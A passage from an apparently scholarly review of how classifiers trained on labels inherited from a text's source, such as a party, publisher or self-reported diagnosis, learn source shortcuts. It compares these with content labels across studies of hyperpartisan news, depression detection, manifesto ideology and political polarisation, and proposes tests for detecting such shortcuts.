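On the Trump sentences, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.503 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.574, both below the 0.630 of a support-vector machine trained on the students' labels. Letting Gemini reason before answering lowered its score to 0.523, mainly because it labelled more sentences populist. Giving it 128 examples and the frequency of each label raised its score to 0.628. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 on the students' labels raised its score from 0.582 to 0.740.

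Chalkidis and colleagues also used language models to write new populist sentences for training. Adding 1,200 of these lowered RoBERTa's score from 0.722 to 0.710, but adding 500 that the researchers selected from them raised it to 0.750. Repeating the existing populist sentences five times worked almost as well, at 0.746.

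## Experiments that compare inherited labels with content labels

The most direct way to measure how much content labels improve a classifier is to train two classifiers for the same task, one on each kind of label, and compare them on texts that people have read and judged.

### The hyperpartisan news competition

*SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles that take an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint. The organisers gave each of 754,000 articles its publisher's label, using lists from BuzzFeed News and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also collected political articles that readers had rated individually on a five-point scale, and kept 1,273 after dropping those with low agreement or an overall rating of "not sure". Teams could train on 645 of these reader-labelled articles. The other 628, half of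 them hyperpartisan, formed the main test set and shared no publisher with the 645.

The winning team reached 82.2%. It used ELMo, a pretrained language model, to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and trained a convolutional network on these lists using only the 645 reader-labelled articles. The team also tried to include the publisher-labelled articles but found no way to improve its results with them. The second-placed team also trained on the reader-labelled articles. Hanawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2019), in *The Sally Smedley Hyperpartisan News Detector at SemEval-2019 Task 4*, came third with 80.9%, using the publisher-labelled articles only to find informative phrases.

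Kiesel and colleagues name five teams that trained only on publisher labels. These teams had accuracies of 57.8%, 60.2%, 67.5%, 72.5% and 72.9%, and the best of them ranked 20th out of 42. The precision and recall of the three least accurate teams imply that they flagged 74% to 85% of the test articles as hyperpartisan.

These teams also used different models and features, which greatly affected accuracy. One team that applied a pretrained BERT directly scored 50.3%, although Hanawa and colleagues did well with a linear classifier built partly on BERT's representations. A comparison within one team is therefore more informative. Yeh, Loni and Schuth (2019) report in *Tom Jumbo-Grumbo at SemEval-2019 Task 4* that a few hand-labelled articles raised their classifiers' accuracy from around 60% to near 80%. They used support-vector machines and logistic regression, with no fine-tuned language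 model, and finished fourth.

The organisers had expected the size of the large set to outweigh its wrong labels. They suggest that it failed to do so because the most useful articles are the ones with wrong labels. A neutral report from a hyperpartisan publisher could help a classifier learn to separate hyperpartisan language from house style, but the report inherits the label "hyperpartisan".

Three teams tried to remove labelling errors from the publisher-labelled articles by training a model on the reader-labelled ones and discarding every publisher-labelled article where the model's prediction differed from the label. They scored between 74.2% and 79.1%. This kind of filter also discards correctly labelled articles that the model misclassifies, so the articles it keeps may add little to what the model has already learned.

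A second test used 4,000 publisher-labelled articles, again from publishers that were not in the corresponding training data. The team that did best on it scored 70.6% but ranked 27th on the main, reader-labelled test. The winner of the main test came eighth on the publisher-labelled one, with 64.3%. The published results give each team's best submission on each test, so a team's two scores may come from different models. Even so, how well a team predicted publisher labels was a poor guide to how well it predicted readers' judgements.

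### The Delft comparison

Yeh's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using Publisher Partisanship for Partisan News Detection* (2019), compared the two kinds of label more systematically. Yeh also led the fourth-placed team, so the two results are not fully independent. Yeh again used logistic regression and support-vector machines, with six feature sets and two data sets. For each data set, Yeh tested every classifier on the same reader-labelled articles.

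The English data came from the competition. The Dutch data, described in *DpgMedia2019* (2019), came from 11 newspapers owned by the company DPG Media. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting partisan articles:

| Features | English, publisher labels | English, reader labels | Dutch, publisher labels | Dutch, reader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 59.8 | 64.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 |
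| Averaged word vectors | 59.5 | 69.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Writing style | 62.8 | 63.3 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
| Topic | 60.2 | 64.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Word lists | 61.2 | 63.9 | 42.4 | 38.2 |
| Combined | 60.3 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| Calling every article partisan | 53.9 | 53.9 | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Classifiers trained on reader labels did better than those trained on publisher labels in ten of the twelve comparisons, with an average gain of 5.6 points in English and 2.5 in Dutch. They also used far less data, which in English meant about 390 articles instead of 300,000. More publisher-labelled articles would probably not have closed the gap, since F1 was about the same with 5,000 as with 300,000.

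Classifiers trained on publisher labels had higher recall, meaning that they found more of the partisan articles. With word sequences, for example, recall on the English data was 94.7% for publisher labels and 57.9% for reader labels. But precision with publisher labels was only 43.7%, which implies that the classifier flagged about 80% of the test articles. Yeh recommends such classifiers for screening articles before an editor inspects them, but the editor would still have to read about four in five.

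The Dutch publisher labels were especially weak. Yeh averaged the political self-descriptions of each newspaper's subscribers and labelled the three papers with the most left-leaning readers partisan. Readers later judged 115 of 427 articles from those papers partisan (26.9%), compared with 86 of 339 from the other papers (25.4%). The labels therefore contained almost no information about how often a paper's articles were partisan, although *DpgMedia2019* defends publisher labels as containing "more information than noise".

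A classifier using word sequences could still reproduce the Dutch publisher labels, with an F1 of 87.0 on a random split and 58.7 on publishers it had not seen in training. The English score fell from 90.6 to 65.4. Since the Dutch labels carried so little information about content, most of that 87.0 must have come from other differences between the newspapers.

Yeh then chose the classifiers' settings using their scores on articles from publishers absent from the training data, but this did not consistently improve results on articles labelled by readers. Those scores also relied on inherited labels, so they could not show which classifier detected partisanship best.

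Removing features that identified publishers raised the F1 for word sequences on the English data from 59.8 to 63.4, nearly as high as with reader labels. On the Dutch data, F1 fell by one point.

The English comparison has a flaw that favours reader labels. Yeh described no rule for keeping publishers apart when splitting the 645 articles into training and test sets, so a classifier trained on reader labels may have recognised some publishers in the test. A classifier trained on publisher labels had less chance to do so because its training articles came mostly from other outlets. This cannot fully explain the advantage of reader labels, because the competition kept publishers apart and its best teams still relied on reader labels. In the Dutch data, both kinds of training articles came from the same 11 newspapers.

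### Depression and the author's diagnosis

Mental health research has a similar problem. Many data sets label social media users as depressed if they have written something like "I was just diagnosed with depression", and then put all of their posts in the depressed group. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers apply one such diagnosis to posts from periods of varying length but have not examined how this affects what a model learns.

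Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, found that models performed substantially worse when moved from one platform to another. They also identified confounding factors that could lead researchers to overestimate how well their classifiers work.

Transfer can also fail within a single platform. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that three Reddit data sets differ in the forums they include, the period they cover and how they identify depressed users. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three. Two of them, RSDD and eRisk, rely on users' own reports of a diagnosis. The third, TRT, takes its depressed users from a depression forum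 and its control group from a general question forum.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to limit what a classifier could learn from these labels. They started from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression, and built their model in two stages:

1. They trained nine classifiers on BERT's representations of individual posts, one for each symptom in the questionnaire, such as poor sleep or loss of interest. The training labels came from phrases such as "can't sleep", with rules to exclude posts about other people or hypothetical cases.
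2. They froze these classifiers and trained a final model to predict whether a user was depressed. It could use only the symptom classifiers' internal outputs for up to 400 of the user's posts.

For comparison, another model received BERT's representations directly. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) and the F1 score for depressed users:

| Training data | Test data | BERT: AUC | Symptoms: AUC | BERT: F1 | Symptoms: F1 |
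|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

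BERT was better within each data set, but the symptom model had a higher F1 in all six transfers. Its AUC was only about 0.03 higher on average. When the models trained on TRT were tested on eRisk, F1 doubled but AUC hardly changed, so much of that gain came from a better cut-off rather than from ranking users more accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues also added a tenth output that could learn anything that helped predict the diagnosis labels. After training on TRT, this version had an AUC of 0.59 on RSDD, lower than both other models. A single unrestricted output was apparently enough to reintroduce shortcuts. For one depressed user, the posts that most influenced BERT and this version were about topics such as life after college, whereas a model restricted to symptoms relied on posts about low mood and self-esteem. Worries about daily life may have distinguished a depression forum from a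 general one without indicating depression.

This study compares ways of using inherited labels and does not compare inherited labels with human judgements. The researchers still trained the final model on the users' labels and derived the symptom labels from phrases, though they checked the symptom classifiers on 900 hand-labelled examples. The task also differs from labelling single sentences by party, because the model predicts a person's trait from many of their posts. The label therefore belongs to the unit that the model classifies, but a shortcut can still arise from how researchers chose the two groups.

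*Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures*, a later study, tested models on 19,800 posts and comments from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. MentalBERT, a version of BERT for text about mental health, did best overall with an F1 of 0.918, but performance fell consistently when models moved between platforms. This confirms the transfer problem but does not settle the question about labels, because the study compared architectures and platforms rather than labels of different origins.

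### Expert labels on economic sentences

Content labels do not guarantee accurate predictions for single sentences. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (Ncib, January 2025) compared 12 models and model variants on 13,304 sentences from the British Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos for six elections between 1987 and 2010. Both experts and paid online workers had coded the sentences.

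Ncib fine-tuned three models on 1,000 sentences that experts had coded as left-wing, neutral or right-wing, then tested them on the rest. To score a manifesto, he compared its numbers of right-wing and left-wing sentences:

score = log[(R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)]

The results for the fine-tuned models, measured against the experts, were as follows:

| Model | F1, left-wing | F1, neutral | F1, right-wing | Correlation across manifestos |
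|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS, a RoBERTa model for political text | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| DistilBERT | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

Averaging over a manifesto hides many sentence-level errors. The correlation of 0.86 also depends heavily on differences between parties. Within parties, the correlation for POLITICS was 0.60 for the Conservatives, 0.54 for the Liberal Democrats and 0.25 for Labour, compared with −0.26 for RoBERTa on Labour.

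As with the populism scores, a model that only recognised parties could produce a high overall correlation. If differences between parties accounted for 74% of the variance in the experts' manifesto scores, giving every manifesto its party's average score would produce a correlation of √0.74, or 0.86. The positive correlations within parties suggest that POLITICS did more than recognise parties, but each is based on only six manifestos. Under the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the Conservative correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95.

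Ncib prompted GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. The model's F1 scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.68, and its correlation was 0.97 overall but only 0.09 within the Conservative manifestos. Low correlations within a party are therefore not specific to fine-tuning, and may arise partly because a party's manifestos differ little from one another.

The fine-tuned POLITICS model also did worse on 900 sentences from House of Commons speeches, where its F1 for right-wing sentences fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Ncib coded the speeches himself, so both the type of text and the coder had changed. The choice of coder matters, because for neutral manifesto sentences the same model scored 0.56 against the experts' labels but 0.25 against the online workers' labels.

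No model in this comparison was trained on party labels, so the comparison cannot show how much the expert labels helped. The manifesto-level correlation of 0.86 is close to the 0.84 that Di Cocco and Monechi found between an expert survey and their populism scores, which were based on inherited labels. The two studies measure different concepts, but agreement this high is evidently possible with either kind of label.

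### What changes along with the label

In most of these studies, the origin of the label changes together with something else:

| Comparison | Unit of text | Size of training data | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition teams | Articles in both cases | Up to 750,000 or 645 articles | Models, features, publishers |
| Yeh, English | Articles in both cases | 300,000 or about 390 articles | Publishers, class balance, average length |
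| Yeh, Dutch | Articles in both cases | 103,812 or about 460 articles | Class balance, choice of articles |
| Di Cocco and Monechi, Italian manifestos | Sentences in both cases | Sentences from the same manifestos | Few, but the main comparison used party averages |

Classifiers trained on content labels did better with less data, which strengthens the case for those labels. Differences between the articles are harder to discount. Both of the competition's sets concentrated on political news, but they came from mostly different publishers, and the publisher-labelled articles averaged 805 words, compared with 547 for the reader-labelled ones. A classifier trained on the small set may have benefited from training articles that were more like the test articles.

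None of these studies isolates the effect of labelling sentences instead of longer texts. Di Cocco and Monechi come close to isolating the effect of the label's origin, since they used sentences throughout. The duplicated German manifesto in their data suggests that the length of the labelled unit matters, but it is a single document, and there is no matching test on content labels.

A better experiment would vary both factors independently. Researchers could collect speeches from perhaps 20 parties and hide the speakers and party names from coders. One group of coders would judge every sentence and another would grade whole speeches. The researchers would then fine-tune the same pretrained model in four ways:

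| | Sentences | Whole speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Party's label | A | B |
| Coders' labels | C | D |

All four versions would use the same speeches, which would keep topics, speakers and the total amount of text constant. The test would use speeches from parties absent from training, with coders' grades as the correct answers. For versions A and C, the researchers would combine the sentence predictions into a score for each speech and use separate speeches to choose the cut-off. They would repeat the experiment with different parties held out, because results can depend heavily on which parties are excluded from training.

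If A, B, C and D stand for the four accuracies, the benefit of using sentences is C − D with content labels and A − B with inherited ones. The quantity of interest is

(C − D) − (A − B)

A clearly positive value would mean that short units help more when someone has judged each one. A value near zero would mean that any benefit of short units does not depend on where the label came from. Splitting speeches also creates more training examples, so the researchers should train another version of C on one randomly chosen sentence per speech. That version would have as many labels as D but much less text. A further version could give each sentence the grade of its whole speech, to measure the harm from copying content labels from speeches to sentences.

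Existing data would allow part of this experiment. Every sentence in Ncib's collection has both an expert label and a party. A researcher could fine-tune one model on 1,000 sentences with expert labels and another on the same sentences with party labels, marking Labour's "left-wing", the Liberal Democrats' "neutral" and the Conservatives' "right-wing". The researcher would then test both models on the same expert-coded sentences. Three parties are too few for a convincing source-held-out test, but any difference between the models would come from the labels, because the training sentences would be the same.

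## When a learned source shortcut does harm and when it does not

A classifier that recognises the source instead of the target concept still works for some tasks. An archivist could use it to sort unsigned leaflets by party, but it could not pick out the populist sentences in a leaflet. The harm depends on what the researcher wants to know and how often a text's correct label differs from the one inherited from its source.

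### New texts from familiar sources

In the extreme case, a classifier identifies every familiar source perfectly and returns that source's label. On new texts from the same sources, it scores 100% against the inherited labels. If readers would label a share m of these texts differently based on their content, the classifier agrees with readers on the remaining 1 − m. A test on inherited labels cannot measure m, because the score is 100% whatever m is.

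m varies widely. It appears to be about 3% in the AllSides collection. In the invented example with two parties, a perfect party identifier would agree with readers on 55% of sentences. In Yeh's Dutch newspapers, a perfect newspaper identifier would have agreed with readers on only 48% of articles, whereas labelling every article non-partisan would have agreed with them on 74%.

A source shortcut does little harm when nearly everything a source publishes fits its label, as with an outlet that prints only satire. Real classifiers recognise sources imperfectly and usually learn some content as well, so 1 − m is a benchmark rather than a forecast. A researcher can estimate the mismatch rate m by asking readers to judge a random sample of texts from those sources. With 400 texts and a mismatch rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points.

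### Texts from unfamiliar sources

A classifier that predicts labels by recognizing the source has no learned label for a source it was not trained on, so its prediction depends on which training source the new one resembles. Fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on AllSides articles fell from about 80% to 37% when their outlets were missing from the training data.

*On Measurement Validity and Language Models* (2024) provides the best evidence that the harm can be small. Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues were concerned that models learn the language patterns of particular groups instead of the concept that researchers want to measure. They compared how biased training data affected three types of classification model, using four data sets that covered nine types of group in total. All three types of model learned biases, but the effects on validity were "surprisingly small". BERT-NLI was the most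 robust. Training it on biased data lowered its average macro-F1 on the test set by 0.4%, and its probability of making an error rose by only 0.8% on groups absent from the training data.

BERT-NLI learns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, before it is trained on the researcher's data. The researcher then pairs each text with a sentence describing a category, such as "This text supports immigration", and the model judges whether the description follows from the text. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT gets no such description and has to learn what the category means from the training examples alone. According to *My PhD*, Laurer's summary of the dissertation that contains this study, both models have knowledge of language, but ordinary BERT lacks knowledge of the task. A model that already has a usable idea of the category has less need to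 rely on whatever else separates the examples.

How far the result applies to inherited labels depends on how the data were labelled, and the evidence on that is indirect. Laurer's dissertation, *Language Models as Measurement Tools*, describes supervised classification as training on texts that people have categorised manually. *Less Annotating, More Classifying*, an earlier paper by the same team, says this usually requires thousands of manually annotated examples. The labels in the 2024 study were therefore most likely content labels, and the bias most likely came from which texts the training sample included.

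That is a much milder condition than label inheritance. Suppose that two groups contribute equal numbers of training texts, and that 70% of the first group's texts belong to a category, compared with 30% of the second's. A model that recognised the group could predict 70% of the labels, but its errors on the other 30% would raise its loss. The overlap measure α that Liu and colleagues used for Bible translations can quantify the difference. With the group in place of the passage and the category in place of the translation, α is 0.88, where 1 means that the group gives no information about the label. It is 0.47 if the shares are 90% and 10%, and always 0 with inherited labels.

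In that experiment, RoBERTa lost about 5 points when α in the training data fell from 1 to 0.6, but 31 points when it fell to 0. A model can therefore lose little when the samples are skewed but far more when the source determines the label. The headline figures also describe only the most robust of the three model types, and they are averages over nine types of group, so a large loss on one type may not show.

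Instructions also may not protect a model trained on inherited labels. If a researcher pairs each of party A's 1,000 sentences with the description "This sentence is populist" and marks every pair as true, the description is wrong for 850 of them. With enough such training, the model would probably learn to disregard what the description means. Training on fewer examples might preserve more of its earlier knowledge, but that would need testing.

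A narrow way of collecting texts can do serious damage even when the labels describe the texts themselves. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (2025) tested classifiers of hate speech against identity groups. The creators of one of its data sets had used a particular sentence structure to collect texts, so every text in the set had that structure. The bias was therefore a sentence pattern rather than a source. Classifiers trained on this set lost around 20 points on a second set with more varied sentences. The two sets also differed in which identity groups they covered, but that explained only part of the drop.

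The same dissertation gives an encouraging example of transfer to new sources. BERT-NLI models trained on 674 or 1,674 texts in one or two languages validly predicted how party families stood on immigration in eight other languages and ten other countries. Party names and national slogans from the training countries would have helped little there. However, the comparison was between whole party families, so it is weaker evidence of accuracy on individual texts.

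### Change within one source over time

A perfect source identifier gives a party the same score every year, so a researcher using it to test whether the party had become more populist would always find no change. An imperfect one is more misleading because its scores change over time, possibly for reasons unrelated to populism.

The German manifestos allow a rough calculation. The random forest flagged every AfD sentence that contained the party's name, about 15% of the total, and about 7% of the rest, which gave the party its score of 0.21. If the party had mentioned itself in 30% of its sentences and changed nothing else, its score would have been

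0.30 + 0.70 × 0.07 ≈ 0.35

A graph would show populism rising by two thirds. A party that dropped its name from its manifesto would appear to have become moderate.

A change of government can have a similar effect. If a classifier has learned to associate attacks on ministers with one party, that party's score may fall when it takes office, even if its ideology hasn't changed. The Canadian classifiers failed when the parties had exchanged roles, which suggests that classifiers can rely heavily on language that depends on whether a party is in government or opposition. But a populist party that enters government may also stop attacking the elite, so a lower score could reflect a real change. Researchers have to read the texts to tell whether the party has dropped its anti-elitist arguments or only its opposition vocabulary.

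A classifier that identifies sources well can correctly measure some changes over time, such as whether parties on a populist list account for a growing share of the political posts on a platform. That share depends on the mix of sources. But a researcher would be wrong to read the same trend as evidence that politicians have changed how they write.

The most direct check is to hand-code a sample of the source's texts from the beginning and end of the period, with the dates and party names hidden. Because populist sentences are rare, a researcher needs about 430 sentences from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level. A quicker first step is to mask the party's name and score the texts again. If the trend disappears, it came from the name, but if it remains, other source cues may still be responsible.

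### Single texts and averages

Averaging a classifier's predictions over many texts does not remove errors that depend on the source, although researchers often use such averaging to defend an inaccurate classifier. The averages can correctly separate two parties while placing the members of each party in the wrong order.

Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, made a comparison that bears closely on this. They estimated the left-right positions of 98 US senators from 100 randomly chosen tweets each, using two approaches:

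- They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets, using about a million tweets by members of Congress. These labels were inherited from the authors. A tweet's position was its typicality as a Republican tweet minus its typicality as a Democratic one.
- They asked general-purpose language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to place each tweet on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), without any training on party labels. The models could decline to score tweets without political content.

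Both approaches estimated a senator's position by averaging over the senator's tweets. Le Mens and Gallego compared these averages with a standard measure based on how senators voted in the same Congress. The best language models matched the voting measure more closely than BERT did, both across all senators and within each party.

This result is more striking because BERT had probably been trained on many other tweets by the same senators. Its training tweets came from the Congress in which they were sitting and from the one before. Recognising the author could help BERT choose the right party, but could not help it rank two Democrats from left to right, because both had the same label in training.

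Within a party, BERT's score measures how recognisable a tweet is as that party's, which is related to ideology but can differ from it. A senator who writes mainly about local fisheries may look less typical of the party than a colleague who repeats its slogans, even if the two vote alike. A senator who attacks the party leadership from the far left may also look untypical, and so appear closer to the centre.

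The researchers found the same weakness in single tweets. They asked 597 people to rate 30 tweets each to get average ratings for 899 tweets by members of Congress. The classifiers trained on party labels did not match the best language models, especially on differences within a party. The ratings were less reliable within parties, at 0.80 for Democratic tweets and 0.87 for Republican ones, against 0.92 overall. Since a measure's correlation with a benchmark cannot normally exceed the square root of the benchmark's reliability, the highest correlations possible are about 0.89, 0.93 and 0.96 respectively. These limits are the same for both approaches, so they do not explain why BERT fell behind.

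The difference in labels may not be the whole explanation, because the language models were also much larger. A second test by Le Mens and Gallego suggests that size mattered. They trained another BERT classifier on content labels, which were crowd workers' ratings of sentences from British manifestos, and it still did no better than the best language models at placing the manifestos. They did not compare two copies of BERT that differed only in their labels, with one trained on party labels and the other on readers' ratings of the same tweets.

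Language models can also infer a party from a tweet, and the party's reputation can then influence the score, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers found with explicit party names. But a model that relied only on party reputation would give all members of a party similar scores. The best models' scores closely matched votes within each party, which indicates that these models also used other information. On single tweets, they were about as accurate as the average of four or more human raters.

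When a classifier is trained on inherited labels, averaging its output over many texts can be adequate for separating groups that the labels already separate. This adds little, because the researcher already had the labels. The reshuffling test on party manifestos showed that such averages can agree with expert ratings even when the texts are the wrong ones. The averages would be most useful for ranking parties or politicians that share a label, but that is where the shortcut does the most harm.

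### Predictions that feed another analysis

Researchers often use a classifier's output in further analysis, for example to test whether populist posts attract more readers or whether outlets become more partisan before elections. If the classifier has learned a source shortcut, the analysis can produce a convincing result that reflects where the texts came from rather than how populist or partisan they are.

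Suppose each of the two invented parties publishes its 1,000 sentences as posts. Party A has more followers, so its posts get 300 shares each and party B's get 100, whatever they contain. Populist posts average 250 shares and other posts 194, only because more of the populist posts come from party A. A researcher with content labels can compare posts within each party and correctly find no difference. A perfect party identifier labels exactly party A's posts as populist, so populist posts appear to get 200 more shares than the rest. The researcher cannot correct this by comparing posts within a party, because all of a party's posts get the same prediction.

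Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined how the origin of the labels affects an analysis of whether an article's positive or negative sentiment towards a topic influences its label as left, centre or right. Chatterjee compared four sets of labels for the same 1,265 AllSides articles: AllSides' own labels and the predictions of GPT-4o-mini, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on AllSides labels, and Llama 3.3. All four comparisons used the same sentiment measurements, which came from a separate run of Llama 3.3.

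The method, double machine learning, first predicts both the label and the sentiment from the topics in the article. It then relates what is left over of one to what is left over of the other:

Y − E[Y | T] = θ (F − E[F | T]) + ε

Y is the label, coded 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. T stands for the topics, F for the sentiment and θ for the estimated effect. A θ of −0.01 means that one extra unit of positive sentiment moves the label one hundredth of a category to the left.

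The fine-tuned model agreed most closely with the AllSides labels. Its macro-F1 was 72.5 out of 100, compared with 50.1 before fine-tuning and 54.6 for Llama. But Chatterjee concluded that fine-tuning had created a shortcut between sentiment and ideology. The fine-tuned model's labels showed statistically significant effects for three groups of topics, while the AllSides labels showed none.

This inference is weak, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the two are nearly identical. These are the estimates for two groups of topics:

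| Topics | AllSides labels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral politics | −0.014 | −0.015 (significant) | −0.013 |
| Foreign affairs and climate | −0.014 | −0.006 | −0.013 (significant) |

On foreign affairs and climate, fine-tuning brought the model closer to the AllSides labels. Social issues and the Trump presidency provide better evidence for a shortcut, since the fine-tuned model's effects there (−0.023 and +0.018) had the opposite sign to the effects for the AllSides labels. Chatterjee acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to detect effects in the AllSides labels.

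A preprint version of the study, which covers 9,830 articles, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The models without fine-tuning had the shortcut, and fine-tuning reduced it. For sentiment towards Donald Trump, for example, the estimated effect was 0.043 with AllSides labels, 0.045 with the fine-tuned model and 0.106 with Llama. On elections and campaigns, the effects were significant for the two models without fine-tuning but not for the AllSides labels or the fine-tuned model.

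The smaller analysis was published in conference proceedings in July 2026, but it is probably the earlier of the two. Chatterjee notes in the published paper that the data set grew after submission and that the paper omits results from the extension. The preprint has almost eight times as many articles, so its estimates deserve more weight, and the published claim that fine-tuning created a shortcut is uncertain. In both versions, a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its labels will give the right answer in a later analysis.

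Neither version controls for the outlet, which may influence both an article's sentiment and its label. Chatterjee writes that in-house experts at AllSides rate individual articles as well as outlets. If many articles nevertheless have their outlet's rating, the "human" effects are partly differences between outlets, and a model fine-tuned on those labels may also have learned to recognise outlets. Comparing articles within each outlet would remove the problem in principle, but in this collection so few articles differ from their outlet's label that the comparison would have very little variation to use.

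### When the source is the object of study

A classifier should recognise the source when the source is what the researcher wants to know, as in identifying the author of a disputed text or in the Finnish study of how distinctive eight parties sound. The same is true, with more complications, of research that treats a classifier's accuracy as a measurement.

Peterson and Spirling (2018) proposed using classifier accuracy to measure political polarisation in *Classification Accuracy as a Substantive Quantity of Interest*. They trained classifiers to tell Labour from Conservative members of the British House of Commons by their speeches. They took high accuracy as a sign that the parties were polarised and low accuracy as a sign that they were close together. This is useful in Britain because MPs usually vote with their party, so votes reveal little about how far apart the parties are. When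 they applied the method to 78 years of speeches, the results indicated that British politics in the 2010s was about as polarised as in the mid-1960s, a period known for agreement between the parties.

When a classifier predicts a speaker's party to measure polarisation, inherited labels cause no error because the party is the target. Party-level source cues, such as a distinctive vocabulary, are part of polarisation if it means that the parties talk differently, but they should not count if it means that the parties want different policies.

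Individual speakers are a greater threat. Suppose that speeches by the same MP can appear in both training and test data. Let k be the share of test speeches in which the classifier recognises the MP and therefore knows the party, and let a be its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

k + (1 − k)a

If k stays constant, the measure understates changes in polarisation but still shows their direction. A change in k is more harmful because it can change accuracy even when polarisation stays the same. With a fixed at 65%, accuracy rises from 72% to 79% when k rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Longer speeches, or a few members who dominate debate, could therefore look like growing polarisation.

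Evidence from other parliaments is mixed. Speaker recognition seemed to matter little in Çöltekin and colleagues' data, which capped the number of speeches per person, but the Finnish model appeared to rely on it for one prolific Green MP. Limiting the number of speeches per MP should therefore remove much of the risk, and holding out speakers within each session would remove more.

A placebo test could show how much recognition of individual MPs remains. A researcher would divide the MPs in each session into two invented parties, each with half of the real Labour members and half of the real Conservatives, and train the classifier to tell them apart. If speeches were split at random between training and test sets, accuracy above 50% would mainly reflect recognition of individual MPs. If that accuracy tracked the original measure over the decades, the polarisation series would be suspect.

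The parties' roles in government and opposition are harder to separate from polarisation, because the two coincide in almost every session. A steady effect of these roles would simply raise the whole series, but a procedural change that gave more time to questions could raise only part of it. When both main parties govern together, as they did in Britain from 1940 to 1945, the cue largely disappears, so a drop in accuracy could reflect the shared role as well as closer views. Comparing debates with question sessions in each period would help show which part of a trend depends on the setting.

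### Conditions, expected harm and tests

| Use of the classifier | Expected harm from a source shortcut | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the party or outlet of a new text from a familiar source | Little or none | Random split, with duplicate texts removed |
| Judging single texts from familiar sources | Up to the share of texts that depart from their source's label, if the classifier identifies sources perfectly | Content labels on a random sample from those sources |
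| Judging texts from new sources after training on inherited labels | Often large, and different for each set of sources | Several source-held-out tests, scored against content labels |
| Judging texts from new sources after training on content labels from a skewed sample | Small on average for Laurer and colleagues, but larger if the sample is very narrow | Training on balanced and skewed samples of equal size, then comparing errors on unseen groups |
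| Separating groups of parties that have different labels | Small, but the scores add little to the labels | Reshuffling the labels among sources |
| Ranking parties or politicians that share a label | Large | Correlation with votes or content labels within each group |
| Tracking one source over time | Real changes disappear, and changes in names or political role look like changes in the concept | Blind coding of early and late samples, and new scores with names masked |
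| Relating predictions to another variable | The analysis attributes differences between sources to the content of the texts | Repeating the analysis with content labels and comparing texts within each source |
| Measuring how distinct two parties sound | Small if speaker recognition is constant, misleading if it changes | Held-out speakers and invented parties |
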